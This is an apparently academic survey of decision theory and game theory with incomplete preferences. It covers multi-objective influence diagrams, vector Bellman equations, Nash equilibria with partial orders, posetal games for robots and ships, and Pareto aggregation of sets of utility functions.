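Marinescu and colleagues tested their method on random influence diagrams with 15 to 55 chance variables, 5 or 10 decisions, and 2, 3 or 5 objectives. Each variable had two possible values, and the utilities were random numbers between 1 and 30. They generated 20 problems of each size and allowed 20 minutes per problem.

They also tried an approximation that keeps only enough values to come close to all the others. For a tolerance ε, every achievable value must have some kept value that would be at least as good on every objective if multiplied by 1 + ε. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, either of (3.1,2.9) and (3,3.05) can stand for both. Errors build up from step to step, so the method divides the tolerance among the variables. These are some of the results:

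| Chance variables, decisions, objectives | Solved exactly (of 20) | Average exact set | Solved with ε = 0.3 (of 20) | Average approximate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 5, 2 | 16 | 3,601 | 20 | 18 |
| 55, 5, 2 | 5 | 8,227 | 20 | 10 |
| 15, 5, 5 | 7 | 19,973 | 13 | 156 |
| 15, 10, 2 | 11 | 5,516 | 20 | 153 |
| 15, 10, 3 | 0 | – | 12 | 4,429 |

The averages cover only the problems that the method solved, so they probably understate how large the exact sets get. The exact method solved no problems with ten decisions and more than two objectives, and even the approximation solved only two of the 100 problems with ten decisions and five objectives. The approximation's sets are smaller but can be much less accurate, since a tolerance of 0.3 allows a kept value to fall short of another by almost a quarter on every objective.

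Marinescu and colleagues got a similar reduction by asking for a few trade-offs. In the oil problem, the decision maker might say that a payoff of 50 with damage of 12 is better than no payoff and no damage. Other comparisons follow by scaling and adding. If someone has stated preferences for a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and so on, then u is at least as good as v exactly when there are weights qᵢ ≥ 0 such that

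u − v ≥ Σ qᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

on every objective, counting less damage as more of a good. A computer can check this by linear programming. Drilling without testing brings 9 more in payoff than testing and drilling only on a closed pattern, and does 1.42 more damage. At the stated rate, a gain of 9 justifies up to 2.16 in damage, so drilling without testing is better and the four maximal plans become three.

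To test the effect of trade-offs, the team generated 10 problems of each size and 10 random sets of trade-offs for each problem. With 55 chance variables, 5 decisions and 2 objectives, the exact method without trade-offs solved 4 of the 10 problems and found 10,422 maximal values on average. With a single trade-off, it solved 41 of 100 cases and the average fell to 268. With one trade-off in each direction, it solved 76 cases and the average was 90, with a median of 2. The comparison is rough because the solved problems differ between conditions, but the reduction is far too large for that difference to explain all of it.

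For a group, however, each trade-off is a new judgement that everyone has to accept. If Ann thinks a payoff of 50 is worth damage of 12 and Ben has no view, a calculation that includes her trade-off uses her order rather than the shared one.

### Orders of magnitude

One type of partially ordered utility keeps the sets small without any trade-offs. In *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, Marinescu and Wilson (2012) replaced each probability with its rough size and each utility with its rough size and sign. On a scale of powers of ten, a loss of 70 becomes a loss in the tens and a gain of 200 becomes a gain in the hundreds. Adding a gain and a loss of the same order of magnitude gives a value of unknown sign, which is unranked against zero. Marinescu and Wilson proved that any finite set of these values is equivalent to a set of one or two, so the sets never need to hold more than that.

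This method loses precision. In a version of the oil problem with a single objective, a scale of powers of ten leaves two plans tied for best, although their true expected utilities are 42.75 and 20. On a scale of powers of 1,000, all 128 plans tie. In tests on random problems with only positive utilities, a typical plan from the tied set fell less than 10% short of the best expected utility on the finest scale, powers of two. The errors were much larger on coarser scales, and larger still when the problems mixed gains and losses.

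### Plans that need a memory

In 1982, Douglas White extended the Bellman equations to Markov decision processes with several objectives by giving each state a set of maximal values. He considered plans that choose each action using only the current time and state. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that the equations can return values that no such plan can achieve, and corrected the method.

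The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions in a row, which makes 64 plans. A search through all of them found six maximal values. White's equations gave 13 values, the correct six plus seven that no plan achieves, such as (30.0, −7.8).

The extra values come from choosing a continuation separately for each state that might come next. Suppose the process can go to either state at the second step, and the equations pair one state with a continuation that favours the first objective and the other state with one that favours the second. By the third step, the process may be in the same state either way, but the two continuations can require different actions there, so someone who looks only at the current state can't follow both. This problem doesn't arise with a complete ranking, because a continuation that is best from a given state is best however the process got there.

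Mifrani proved that White's equations are correct when there are at most two decisions in a row, when each action's result is certain, or when plans may depend on the states visited so far. Mifrani's software package, *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, includes this kind of dynamic programming along with other methods.

Stachurski (2023), in *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets*, gives general conditions under which the Bellman equation has a unique solution and the standard algorithms find it. The theory covers any partially ordered set of candidate solutions, but that partial order need not come from incomplete preferences. Even if everyone ranks all outcomes, two candidates can be unranked because one assigns a higher value to the first state and the other assigns a higher value to the second.

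Mifrani's result means that if Ann acts at the second step and Ben at the third, Ben may need to know which state Ann faced. That state no longer affects what can happen next, but it determines which of several maximal continuations they are following. The PFU framework provides for this by assuming that whoever decides knows all earlier decisions and observations. Pralet and colleagues suggest that dropping the assumption could suit problems with several decision makers, but note that the best decisions may then have to be random.

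## Can people who share an order still defeat each other's aims?

People who share an order can still end up with a *dominated* outcome, meaning one that their order ranks below another available outcome. This can happen when they act separately, even if they all receive the same outcome, because each controls only part of it. A team that follows one joint plan can avoid this by rejecting any plan that the shared order ranks below another.

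### Two changes to one design

Suppose Ann and Ben are working on the same design. Ann can make a change that adds 2 to its safety score and takes 3 off its speed score, written (2,−3). Ben can make a change worth (−3,2). Each decides alone, the changes add up, and both judge the combined result on each score separately.

| | Ben does nothing | Ben makes his change |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does nothing | (0,0) | (−3,2) |
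| Ann makes her change | (2,−3) | (−1,−1) |

The shared order ranks only one pair of these outcomes, putting (0,0) above (−1,−1). It gives Ann no reason for or against her change, whatever Ben does, so she needs a further judgement to decide. Say she weights safety at 0.8 and speed at 0.2, and Ben does the reverse. Both weightings are completions of the shared order.

| Outcome | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
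|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2,−3) | 1 | −2 |
| (−3,2) | −2 | 1 |
| (−1,−1) | −1 | −1 |

Ann's change is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 to her whether or not Ben makes his, so she makes it. Ben's change is likewise worth 1 to him, so he makes his too. The two changes together give (−1,−1), which both of them rank below (0,0). Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

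If both gave the two scores equal weight, each change would be worth −0.5 and neither would act. With a weight of w on safety, Ann's change is worth 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3, which is positive only if w is above 0.6. Ben's is worth 2 − 5w, which is positive only if w is below 0.4. No single w meets both conditions, so any shared weight prevents the failure. With separate weights, both act whenever Ann's weight on safety is above 0.6 and Ben's is below 0.4, so weights of 0.61 and 0.39 are enough to cause it.

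### Equilibrium when preferences have gaps

The standard solution for people who act separately is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. In *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025) define it for incomplete preferences as a combination from which no player has a deviation she strictly prefers. A deviation to an outcome she doesn't rank against the current one doesn't rule out an equilibrium.

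All four outcomes of Ann and Ben's game are equilibria by this definition. Ann can only add or remove (2,−3), and Ben can only add or remove (−3,2). Either change raises one score and lowers the other, so the new outcome is unranked relative to the old one. The four outcomes also meet a stricter definition, which requires that neither person can switch to an equally good outcome. Going from (−1,−1) to (0,0) would be better for both, but they would have to change together, and the definition covers only changes by one person.

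An equilibrium of this kind is a weak prediction. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) points out that players may leave one "by free will", moving to another equilibrium with an unranked payoff for reasons outside the model. Such moves could leave both Ann and Ben worse off. From (0,0), Ann might move to (2,−3), and Ben might then move to (−1,−1). The shared order ranks neither step as worse, but they finish below where they started. One person in charge of both changes could make the same mistake by considering them one at a time, but could avoid it by comparing all four totals first. Ann and Ben can make that comparison too, but neither can carry out the resulting plan alone.

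### Shapley's games with vector payoffs

The general theory began with a military problem. In a historical note to Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, Fred Rigby recalls doing operations research on a combat situation in which the movement of forces was critical. The paper itself, which Lloyd Shapley had written earlier under the same title (Shapley 1956), considers payoffs that list amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, whose relative values are unknown.

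In Shapley's game, one player wants to raise every component of the payoff vector and the other wants to lower every component. Both can randomise, and they judge a random result by its expected vector. At a *strong* equilibrium point, neither player has a deviation that is at least as good for them on every component and better on at least one. This is the definition we have been using. A *weak* equilibrium point rules out only deviations that are better on every component.

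Shapley proved that the strong points are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary games in which each player gives every component a positive weight and cares only about the weighted sum. For weak points, some of the weights may be zero, though not all. The two players may need different weights even though they began with exactly opposite preferences, and in that case one player's loss in weighted terms no longer equals the other's gain.

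One half of the proof starts from a strategy that maximises a weighted sum of the components, with every weight positive. A deviation that was better on one component and at least as good on the rest would raise that sum, so no such deviation exists.

For the other half, we fix the opponent's strategy and consider the set of expected vectors the player can reach. This set is convex because she can randomise, and it has flat faces because she has finitely many strategies to mix. At an equilibrium, her vector lies on the upper boundary, so some line (or hyperplane, with more than two components) touches the set there and has all of it on one side. The direction perpendicular to this line gives her weights. For strong points, the flat faces make it possible to keep every weight positive. If the set were a disc, its top point would be maximal, but the only line touching it there would be horizontal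 and would give the first component no weight.

Shapley notes that a similar result holds for games that are not zero-sum, so we can apply it to Ann and Ben. If their weights on safety are exactly 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, both are indifferent about their own changes, so every combination of choices, including random ones, is an equilibrium. If they have to use the same weights, the only equilibria are those in which at least one of them never acts, and none of these is dominated. When both act with some probability, they could raise both expected scores by each acting slightly less often. So the dominated equilibria in this game are exactly the ones that need different weights.

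Shapley thought the case for this kind of solution was less compelling outside zero-sum games. Ann and Ben's game supports him, since both want to avoid (−1,−1) and have an obvious reason to talk first. Two players with completely opposed interests could never both gain from a joint change.

Even so, knowing the equilibria can be useful. Rigby argues that they limit the range over which anyone has to compare weights. To predict what Ann and Ben will do, we only need to know whether her weight on safety is above or below 0.6 and whether his is above or below 0.4.

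*Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (Roemer, 2005) extends Shapley's concept to general games and treats the players as organisations. The paper also relates the concept to a model in which each player's internal factions bargain with each other. Ann and Ben could be two departments, each with a faction for safety and a faction for speed. Both departments would support any change that both factions wanted, but they would weight safety and speed differently if the safety faction were stronger in Ann's department.

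### Bade's theorem

Shapley's result depends on vectors and weighted sums. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved a more general one. Replacing each player's preference with a completion of it gives a game with complete preferences. Bade showed that an outcome is an equilibrium of the original game if and only if it is an equilibrium of at least one game formed this way. The preferences must be preorders, but in this general form the theorem requires no convexity or randomisation.

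Any equilibrium under some choice of completions is also an equilibrium of the original game. If a player strictly preferred to deviate in the original game, her completion would keep that preference, so she would want to deviate under the completions too.

Conversely, let x be an equilibrium of the original game. For each player, no outcome she can reach by changing only her own choice is strictly better than x. We add the judgement that x is at least as good as each of these outcomes. This could conflict with her strict preferences only if a chain of her existing judgements, at least one of them strict, ranked some reachable outcome y above x. Transitivity would then make y strictly better than x, which we have ruled out. There is therefore no conflict, and a version of Szpilrajn's theorem fills the remaining gaps in her preferences. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and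 game theories* credits this version to Kotaro Suzumura. Doing this for each player gives a game with complete preferences in which x is an equilibrium.

A dominated equilibrium may survive even if the players use the same completion, which they need not do. Suppose Ann and Ben both value a total by its lower score plus a tenth of the sum of its scores. Then (0,0) is worth 0, (−1,−1) is worth −1.2, and the other two outcomes are worth −3.1. If both have made their changes, neither wants to undo theirs alone, because the value would fall from −1.2 to −3.1. So (−1,−1) and (0,0) are both equilibria under this completion.

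This failure is much easier to fix than the original one. If Ann and Ben agree to undo both changes, neither has a reason to break the agreement, whereas with their original weights each would gain 1 by breaking it. Shared weights avoid both problems here because, in a weighted sum, the value of one person's change doesn't depend on whether the other person makes theirs.

Bade also shows that weighted sums are enough to find the equilibria if each player's preference has a concave vector representation, meaning that an average of two choices scores at least as high on every component as the average of their scores. Her examples come from oligopoly and include a firm that cares about both profits and sales but leaves some trade-offs between them unranked.

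Without concavity, weighted sums can miss equilibria. In an example from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, one player chooses among (4,4), (3,6) and (6,3) once the opponent's choice is fixed. All three are maximal, so she could be in equilibrium at (4,4). But with weight w on the first component and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are 4 for (4,4), 6 − 3w for (3,6) and 3 + 3w for (6,3). No weight ranks (4,4) first, because w would have to be both at least two thirds and at most one third.

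To find such equilibria, Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues use value functions that need only compare an equilibrium with each player's own deviations from it. One such function scores an outcome by the component on which it compares worst with the equilibrium. (4,4) scores 0 and the other two options score −1, so (4,4) ranks first. They apply the method to two competing firms, whose owners want profit and whose managers want revenue, and find an equilibrium that no weighted sum could identify.

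If players can randomise, (4,4) is no longer an equilibrium, because a fair coin toss between (3,6) and (6,3) has an expected payoff of (4.5,4.5), which is higher in both components. This can't happen when each player has a single numerical payoff, because any equilibrium without randomisation is then still an equilibrium when players can randomise. So with incomplete preferences, which outcomes are stable can depend on whether players can randomise.

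Bade acknowledges that games with incomplete preferences have a great many equilibria, because fewer deviations count as improvements. Game theorists often narrow a large set of equilibria by imposing stricter conditions, but she suggests that the usual conditions are less promising here than one might hope.

### Team reward and individual utility

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) classifies problems by whether the agents receive the same vector of results and whether they value it in the same way. Ann and Ben's game belongs to the class "team reward, individual utility". Another example is a group of friends choosing a holiday. They all want low cost, a short walk to the beach, sunshine and museums, and they will all get the same holiday, but each friend values these things differently.

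With a team reward, agents agree on which joint plans are dominated, but they may still choose one. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that a lack of coordination may lead to a very bad result for everyone, and they note that equilibria can be dominated. The problem is considerably harder when agents receive separate rewards, because a plan can be the only undominated one for one agent and dominated for another.

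They describe two ways to coordinate. The agents can look for a stable plan, which no one has an incentive to leave, or they can negotiate a plan and commit to it. Negotiation can reach unstable plans that are better for everyone, provided the agents have to keep to the deal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (0,0) is such a plan. Ann and Ben both prefer it to the only stable outcome, but each would abandon it if nothing held them to the agreement.

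Rădulescu and colleagues also suggest computing the set of potentially best plans first and negotiating only over those. This works if the agents agree, preferably by contract, never to carry out a plan outside the set. Ann and Ben could sign this contract without settling their weights, because they already agree that it should rule out (−1,−1).

Alignment can also be partial. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) covers two-player games in which each player's preferences over goals that unfold over time may be incomplete. It proves that equilibria exist when the players' preferences are fully aligned, partly aligned or completely opposite. In the partly aligned case, the equilibria depend on how far the players' preferences agree and whether one player needs the other's cooperation.

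### Posetal games

Robotic vehicles often have to obey rules that can conflict. *Posetal Games* (Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving each player a set of metrics partially ordered by importance. The name comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every metric on which it does worse, there is a more important metric on which it does better. When no metric is more important than any other, this is the score-by-score comparison that Ann and Ben use.

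In one example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision matters most. Keeping a safe distance and staying inside a marked area matter less, and neither has priority over the other. So the order does not rank leaving the area to keep a safe distance against staying inside and passing too close, but it ranks both above a collision.

Players can refine their preferences by giving one metric priority over another or by merging two into one. A refinement keeps every existing strict preference, so any deviation that was an improvement remains one. Refining preferences can therefore remove equilibria but can't create new ones. Zanardi and colleagues use this to shrink the set of equilibria in a driving game, where each vehicle chooses from a finite set of trajectories.

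*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the refinement theorem to ships. International rules tell each vessel how to behave towards one other vessel, so the rules can conflict when several meet. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn aside for one crossing its path. The paper assumes that the law supplies a public partial order over concerns such as avoiding collisions, and that each operator refines it privately. It calls an outcome legal if each ship violates the law as little as possible given what the others do. By the theorem, every equilibrium under the private preferences is legal.

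Agents can still suffer a shared loss under the theorem, as Ann and Ben's game shows. Under their public order, all four outcomes are equilibria. Their private weightings are permissible refinements, since each merges two metrics of unranked importance into one. After both refinements, only (−1,−1) is still an equilibrium. The refinements create no new equilibria, but they remove every undominated one.

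Refinements can also leave no equilibrium unless players randomise. Suppose the shared result is (1,0) when Ann and Ben make the same choice and (0,1) when they make different ones. The shared order doesn't rank these two results, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. If each uses their original weights, Ann wants to match Ben and Ben wants to differ from Ann, so one of them always wants to change. Zanardi and colleagues give two conditions on preferences, either of which guarantees an equilibrium without randomisation.

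If several equilibria remain, Lercher and colleagues choose among them by a public measure of social value. Their main method, *belief play*, finds the equilibria without requiring anyone to reveal private preferences. Each agent lists the outcomes that would be equilibria given its own true preference and a cautious guess about the others' preferences, which can simply be the public order. The agents exchange lists, and the outcomes on every list are the true equilibria. Ann would list (2,−3) and (−1,−1), the two outcomes in which she acts, and Ben would list (−3,2) and (−1,−1). Only (−1,−1) is on both lists, so it is the only equilibrium and the social measure is not needed.

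Lercher and colleagues tested their framework on seven encounters with two to four ships. They showed that each rule violation in the chosen equilibria was either unavoidable or forced by a conflict with a rule that had higher priority or was unranked relative to it. A simpler method, in which the ships take turns choosing their best response, usually settled within about three rounds. It matched the best social value in every encounter tested, but sometimes needed as many as 20 starting points. Unlike Ann and Ben, the ships share an order of concerns but not a single vector of results, because each ship has its own duties towards the others.

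The *price of anarchy* is the usual measure of how much a group loses when its members act separately. It compares the social cost of the worst equilibrium with that of the best possible outcome. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) derives bounds on the price of anarchy for driving games. But the measure requires a single number for social cost, so Ann and Ben would have to agree on a way to combine safety and speed before they could use it.

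A complete ranking of the criteria doesn't prevent the loss if the players' rankings differ. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studies games in which each player considers a less important goal only as far as it doesn't compromise a more important one. If Ann put safety first and Ben put speed first, both would still make their changes and reach (−1,−1).

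A regulator could prevent this by adding a priority to the public order, such as safety before speed. Ann would then make her change, but Ben would not make his, because it would reduce safety. His old weights would no longer be a permissible refinement, since they let a gain in speed outweigh a loss of safety. The only equilibrium would be (2,−3), which ranks last under Ben's old weights, though no other available outcome is better on both scores.

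## If everyone has the same partial order, must the group have it too?

Suppose a planner ranks options on behalf of Ann and Ben, who share a partial order that leaves (3,1) and (1,3) unranked. The planner's ranking is the *group ranking*. If the planner only has to adopt every judgement that Ann and Ben both make, the group ranking can also rank options that they both leave unranked. If the planner must also avoid judgements that neither of them makes, the group ranking must be the same as their shared order. We assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities, since differing beliefs raise separate problems.

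### Harsanyi's theorem

For complete preferences, the answer follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Individuals 1 to n have utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, the planner has u₀, and all of them rank lotteries by expected utility. *Pareto indifference* requires the planner to find two lotteries equally good whenever every individual does. The *Pareto principle* requires the planner to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does. Danan and colleagues state the theorem in two parts:

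- Pareto indifference holds if and only if u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ for some real numbers θᵢ and γ.
- The Pareto principle holds if and only if this is possible with every θᵢ ≥ 0.

The first part follows from linear algebra. Replacing one lottery with another changes each person's expected utility by a linear function of the change in probabilities. Under Pareto indifference, the planner's expected utility stays the same whenever everyone else's does. The planner's function must then be a weighted sum of the others', because this holds for any linear function that is zero wherever several others are all zero. Pareto indifference allows negative weights, since a planner who reverses all of Ann's preferences is still indifferent whenever she is, but the Pareto principle rules this out.

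If everyone has the same function u, the formula reduces to a multiple of u plus a constant. Under the Pareto principle, the planner then has the same ranking as everyone else, or is indifferent between all lotteries if every weight is zero. Kurata and Nakamura point out that this property no longer holds when preferences are incomplete.

### From single functions to sets

Now let each individual i have a set of utility functions Uᵢ and the planner a set U₀. Danan and colleagues proved that, under a condition explained below, the Pareto principle holds if and only if every function in U₀ has the form

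u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, with each uᵢ taken from Uᵢ and every θᵢ ≥ 0.

Different group functions can use different members of Uᵢ and different weights. In one of the paper's examples, the second person's weight is one quarter in a group function that uses one of his utility functions and three quarters in a group function that uses another.

The group ranking can be more complete than any member's, since U₀ may contain a single function even if every Uᵢ is large. It can also be less complete, as in the earlier case where the group ranks only the pairs on which all its members agree.

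The proof uses the cones introduced earlier, which contain the changes in probabilities that each person considers improvements or neutral. Under the Pareto principle, the planner's cone contains the intersection of the individual cones. Each cone has a *dual cone*, the set of utility functions whose expected value does not fall under any change in the original cone. A larger cone has a smaller dual, because a function has to meet more conditions to belong to it. The planner's dual therefore lies inside the dual of the intersection. By a standard result in convex analysis, the dual of the intersection consists of sums that take one function from each individual's dual, together with the limits of such sums. Apart from the limits, these are the weighted sums in the theorem.

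The extra condition removes the exception by requiring the set of all weighted sums, with any constant added, to be closed, meaning that it contains its limits. Danan and colleagues give two cases in which we can always choose the sets Uᵢ to satisfy this condition. In the first, finitely many utility functions can represent each person's preference. In the second, some change lies in the relative interior of everyone's cone. For complete preferences, this means that there are two lotteries such that everyone strictly prefers the first to the second.

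Their counterexample has four outcomes. Ann's only function gives them the values (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the planner's gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Ben has a function (1, s, t, −1 − s − t) for every s and t with s² + t² ≤ 1. The Pareto principle holds, but no weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's functions equals the planner's, and we can only approach it with ever larger weights. For example, a weight of 99 on Ann's function and 100 on Ben's function with t = 0.01 and s just above −1 gives about (1, −0.995, 1, −1.005).

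### Negative weights under Pareto indifference

With Pareto indifference alone, each person can enter a group function twice, once with a positive weight and once with a negative one, and the two entries can use different functions from that person's set. Danan and colleagues call this *bi-utilitarianism* and illustrate it with another four-outcome example:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben, first function | Ben, second function | Planner |
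|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's set contains his two functions and all their averages. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries only when the lotteries are identical, so any planner satisfies Pareto indifference. This planner's function is Ann's plus twice Ben's first minus Ben's second. It can't be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of Ann's function and one function from Ben's set. Matching the planner's value for w requires a constant of 0, matching y requires a weight of 1 on Ann's function, and matching z requires a weight of 1 on Ben's. The sum would then give x a value of at most 2, but the planner values x at 4.

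The negative weight can make the planner disagree with Ben even when Ann is indifferent. For example, Ann finds a fair coin toss between y and z as good as one between x and w. Ben prefers the y–z toss, since his first function ties the two tosses and his second gives 0.5 to the y–z toss and −0.5 to the x–w toss. But the planner prefers the x–w toss, valuing it at 2 and the y–z toss at 1, which violates the Pareto principle.

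### Filling a shared gap

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same set U and the planner follows the Pareto principle. Apart from its scale and constant, a weighted sum of functions in U is an average of them, and the average is also in U because U is convex. So all the planner's functions must come from U, but the planner doesn't have to use all of U.

In the safety and speed example, U contains every function that puts weight w on safety and 1 − w on speed, for w between 0 and 1. The planner could keep the whole range, narrow it to weights between 0.4 and 0.6, or use 0.5 alone. For every pair that Ann and Ben leave unranked, some weights favour one option and some favour the other, so the planner can rank the pair either way. The planner can't drop any of their judgements that one option is at least as good as another, but a strict preference can weaken to a tie. For example, Ann and Ben prefer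 (1,3) to (1,1), but the two options tie if the planner considers only safety.

### The dual Pareto principle

Kurata and Nakamura argue that the Pareto principle overlooks agreements that include withheld judgements. Suppose Ann prefers policy B to policy A, and Ben can't compare them. The Pareto principle does not apply, but neither of them finds A at least as good as B. Under the *dual Pareto principle*, which Kurata and Nakamura write as Pareto\*, if no one finds x at least as good as y, neither does the group. The group may therefore prefer B or leave the policies unranked, but may not prefer A or rank them equally. If all preferences are complete, including the group's, the dual principle requires only that the group strictly prefer whatever everyone strictly prefers.

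If everyone has the same relation, the two principles together determine the group ranking:

- If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the group, by the Pareto principle.
- Otherwise no one does, because they all have the same relation, and so neither does the group, by the dual principle.

This argument doesn't require lotteries, expected utility or even transitivity. Kurata and Nakamura obtain the same conclusion for sets of utility functions as a corollary of a more general theorem, but we need that theorem only when people's preferences differ.

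The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and assumes that each set Uᵢ is convex and compact (closed and bounded) and contains no constant function. It also assumes a *no-conflict pair*, meaning two outcomes such that every function in every individual's set ranks the first above the second. Under these conditions, the dual principle holds if and only if, for every choice of one function uᵢ from each Uᵢ, the planner's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions plus a constant. The weights must be nonnegative, and at least one must be positive. The Pareto principle instead requires every function in the planner's set to come from some combination of individual functions.

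One direction of the proof is short. If no one finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, each person has some function that ranks q higher. One of the planner's functions is a weighted sum of these, so it also ranks q higher, and the planner does not find p at least as good as q.

For the other direction, suppose some combination has no matching group function. The weighted sums of the chosen functions form a cone that meets the planner's cone only at zero, so a hyperplane separates the two cones. The no-conflict pair makes the separation strict on the individuals' side. After some rescaling, Kurata and Nakamura turn the hyperplane's coefficients into a lottery p and compare it with the lottery q that makes all outcomes equally likely. Each chosen function ranks p above q, so no one finds q at least as good as p. But every function in the planner's set ranks q at least as high as p,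 which violates the dual principle.

So if everyone's set contains the same function, the planner's set also contains it, up to scale and a constant, because if we choose that function for everyone, any weighted sum is a multiple of it. Under the Pareto principle alone, the planner's set could omit it.

Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker rule, which requires only that the planner leave unranked any two options that everyone leaves unranked. Like Pareto indifference, this rule allows negative weights.

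### When the orders only partly overlap

For example, suppose that Ann accepts any weight on safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and Ben accepts any from 0.5 to 0.7. A weighted sum of one of Ann's functions and one of Ben's has a weight between theirs, so the Pareto principle keeps the planner's weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The dual principle requires the planner to accept at least one weight between Ann's and Ben's for every pair of weights they might choose. If they choose the same weight, the planner must accept it too, so the planner's interval must contain every weight they both accept, from 0.5 to 0.6. Any interval that contains this range also satisfies the dual principle for all other pairs.

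We can check this with changes that gain safety and lose speed. Each is an improvement when the weight on safety, w, is above a break-even value. For example, gaining 6 on safety and losing 4 on speed is worth 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4, which is positive when w is above 0.4.

| Change in (safety, speed) | Break-even weight | Ann | Ben | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −2) | 0.2 | Better | Better | Better |
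| (6, −4) | 0.4 | Unranked | Better | Better or unranked |
| (4.5, −5.5) | 0.55 | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| (3.5, −6.5) | 0.65 | Worse | Unranked | Worse or unranked |
| (2, −8) | 0.8 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The planner has a choice only when one person has a view and the other doesn't. The planner's lowest weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and the highest anything from 0.6 to 0.7. With more people, the planner's lowest weight must lie between the smallest and largest of their lowest weights, and the planner's highest weight must lie between the smallest and largest of their highest weights.

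If the intervals don't overlap, the planner has more freedom. Suppose Ann accepts weights from 0.2 to 0.4, and Ben from 0.6 to 0.8. A planner who uses only 0.5 satisfies both principles and has a complete ranking, even though Ann and Ben each leave some changes unranked. This is possible because they never leave the same change unranked. For example, when the break-even weight is 0.5, Ann finds the change worse and Ben finds it better. So the dual principle can require more indecision in a group whose members are undecided about the same things than in one whose members disagree.

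Kurata and Nakamura also study a weaker requirement, *Non-Reversal*. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the planner must not find y at least as good as x. In the original example, the planner then only has to accept at least one weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Keeping or resolving shared indecision

The two principles answer the question only for a planner who accepts both, and the dual principle is easier to dispute. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, defend it by arguing that people who withhold judgement have some reason for doing so. An example from Sen supports them. A man, Ashraf, can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, in which no one would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Sen argues that Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still find neither choice at least as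 good as the other. If everyone in a group reached this conclusion, a planner who ranked one choice higher would be making a judgement that no one in the group shares. The group could still act, because both choices are maximal.

A planner who needs one rule for all possible groups has another reason to keep shared gaps. In *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012) study rules that assign a group set to every possible combination of individual sets. They assume that there are at least three outcomes, that the Pareto principle holds, and that the group's possible utilities for any two options depend only on the individuals' possible utilities for those two. The group set must then be built from weighted sums of the individuals' whole sets, so the rule cannot select one function and discard the rest. If everyone has the set U, these sums only rescale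 U or shift it by a constant, and every shared gap remains unless all the weights are zero. This doesn't contradict the 2015 theorem, which concerns a single group and so lets the planner choose functions for that group.

However, a group may need a complete ranking so that it can always choose between options. If there is even one shared gap, no complete ranking satisfies the dual principle, since the planner would have to strictly prefer each of the two options to the other. To get around this, Kurata and Nakamura suggest first aggregating the incomplete preferences and then completing the result in a separate step. The group ranking from the first step satisfies the dual principle, though the completed ranking does not.

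A series of moves between unranked outcomes can end at an outcome that everyone ranks below the starting point, as with Ann and Ben's two changes. A fixed completion also prevents this, by giving both scores fixed positive weights and allowing the planner to move only to outcomes with a higher total.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues against gaps in the ordering. One premise is *Negative Dominance*, on which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The other is a weak Pareto principle for prospects, on which one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

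The premises conflict in the following case. For both Ann and Ben, a career in law and a career in music are unranked, even if the legal career is slightly improved. Under the first plan, a coin toss makes both of them lawyers or both musicians. Under the second, the coin decides which of them gets the improved legal career, and the other becomes a musician. Each has better prospects under the second plan, because the improved legal career replaces the ordinary one. But between any outcome of the first plan and any outcome of the second, at least one person switches between careers that are unranked for them. If the planner therefore leaves all these outcomes unranked, Negative Dominance implies that the second plan isn't better.

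Those who accept gaps can reject Negative Dominance. The set-of-functions model violates it, since a toss between (3,1) and (1,3) is better than a certain (1.9,1.9), although neither (3,1) nor (1,3) is. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence whenever preferences are incomplete on a sufficiently rich set of options, and develops a consistent theory that gives up independence instead. In the example with scores, giving up Negative Dominance seems reasonable because the toss does better on average on both things that matter. The argument from Negative Dominance also counts against Ann's and Ben's own gaps, so it gives more reason to doubt the order they share than to have the planner complete it.

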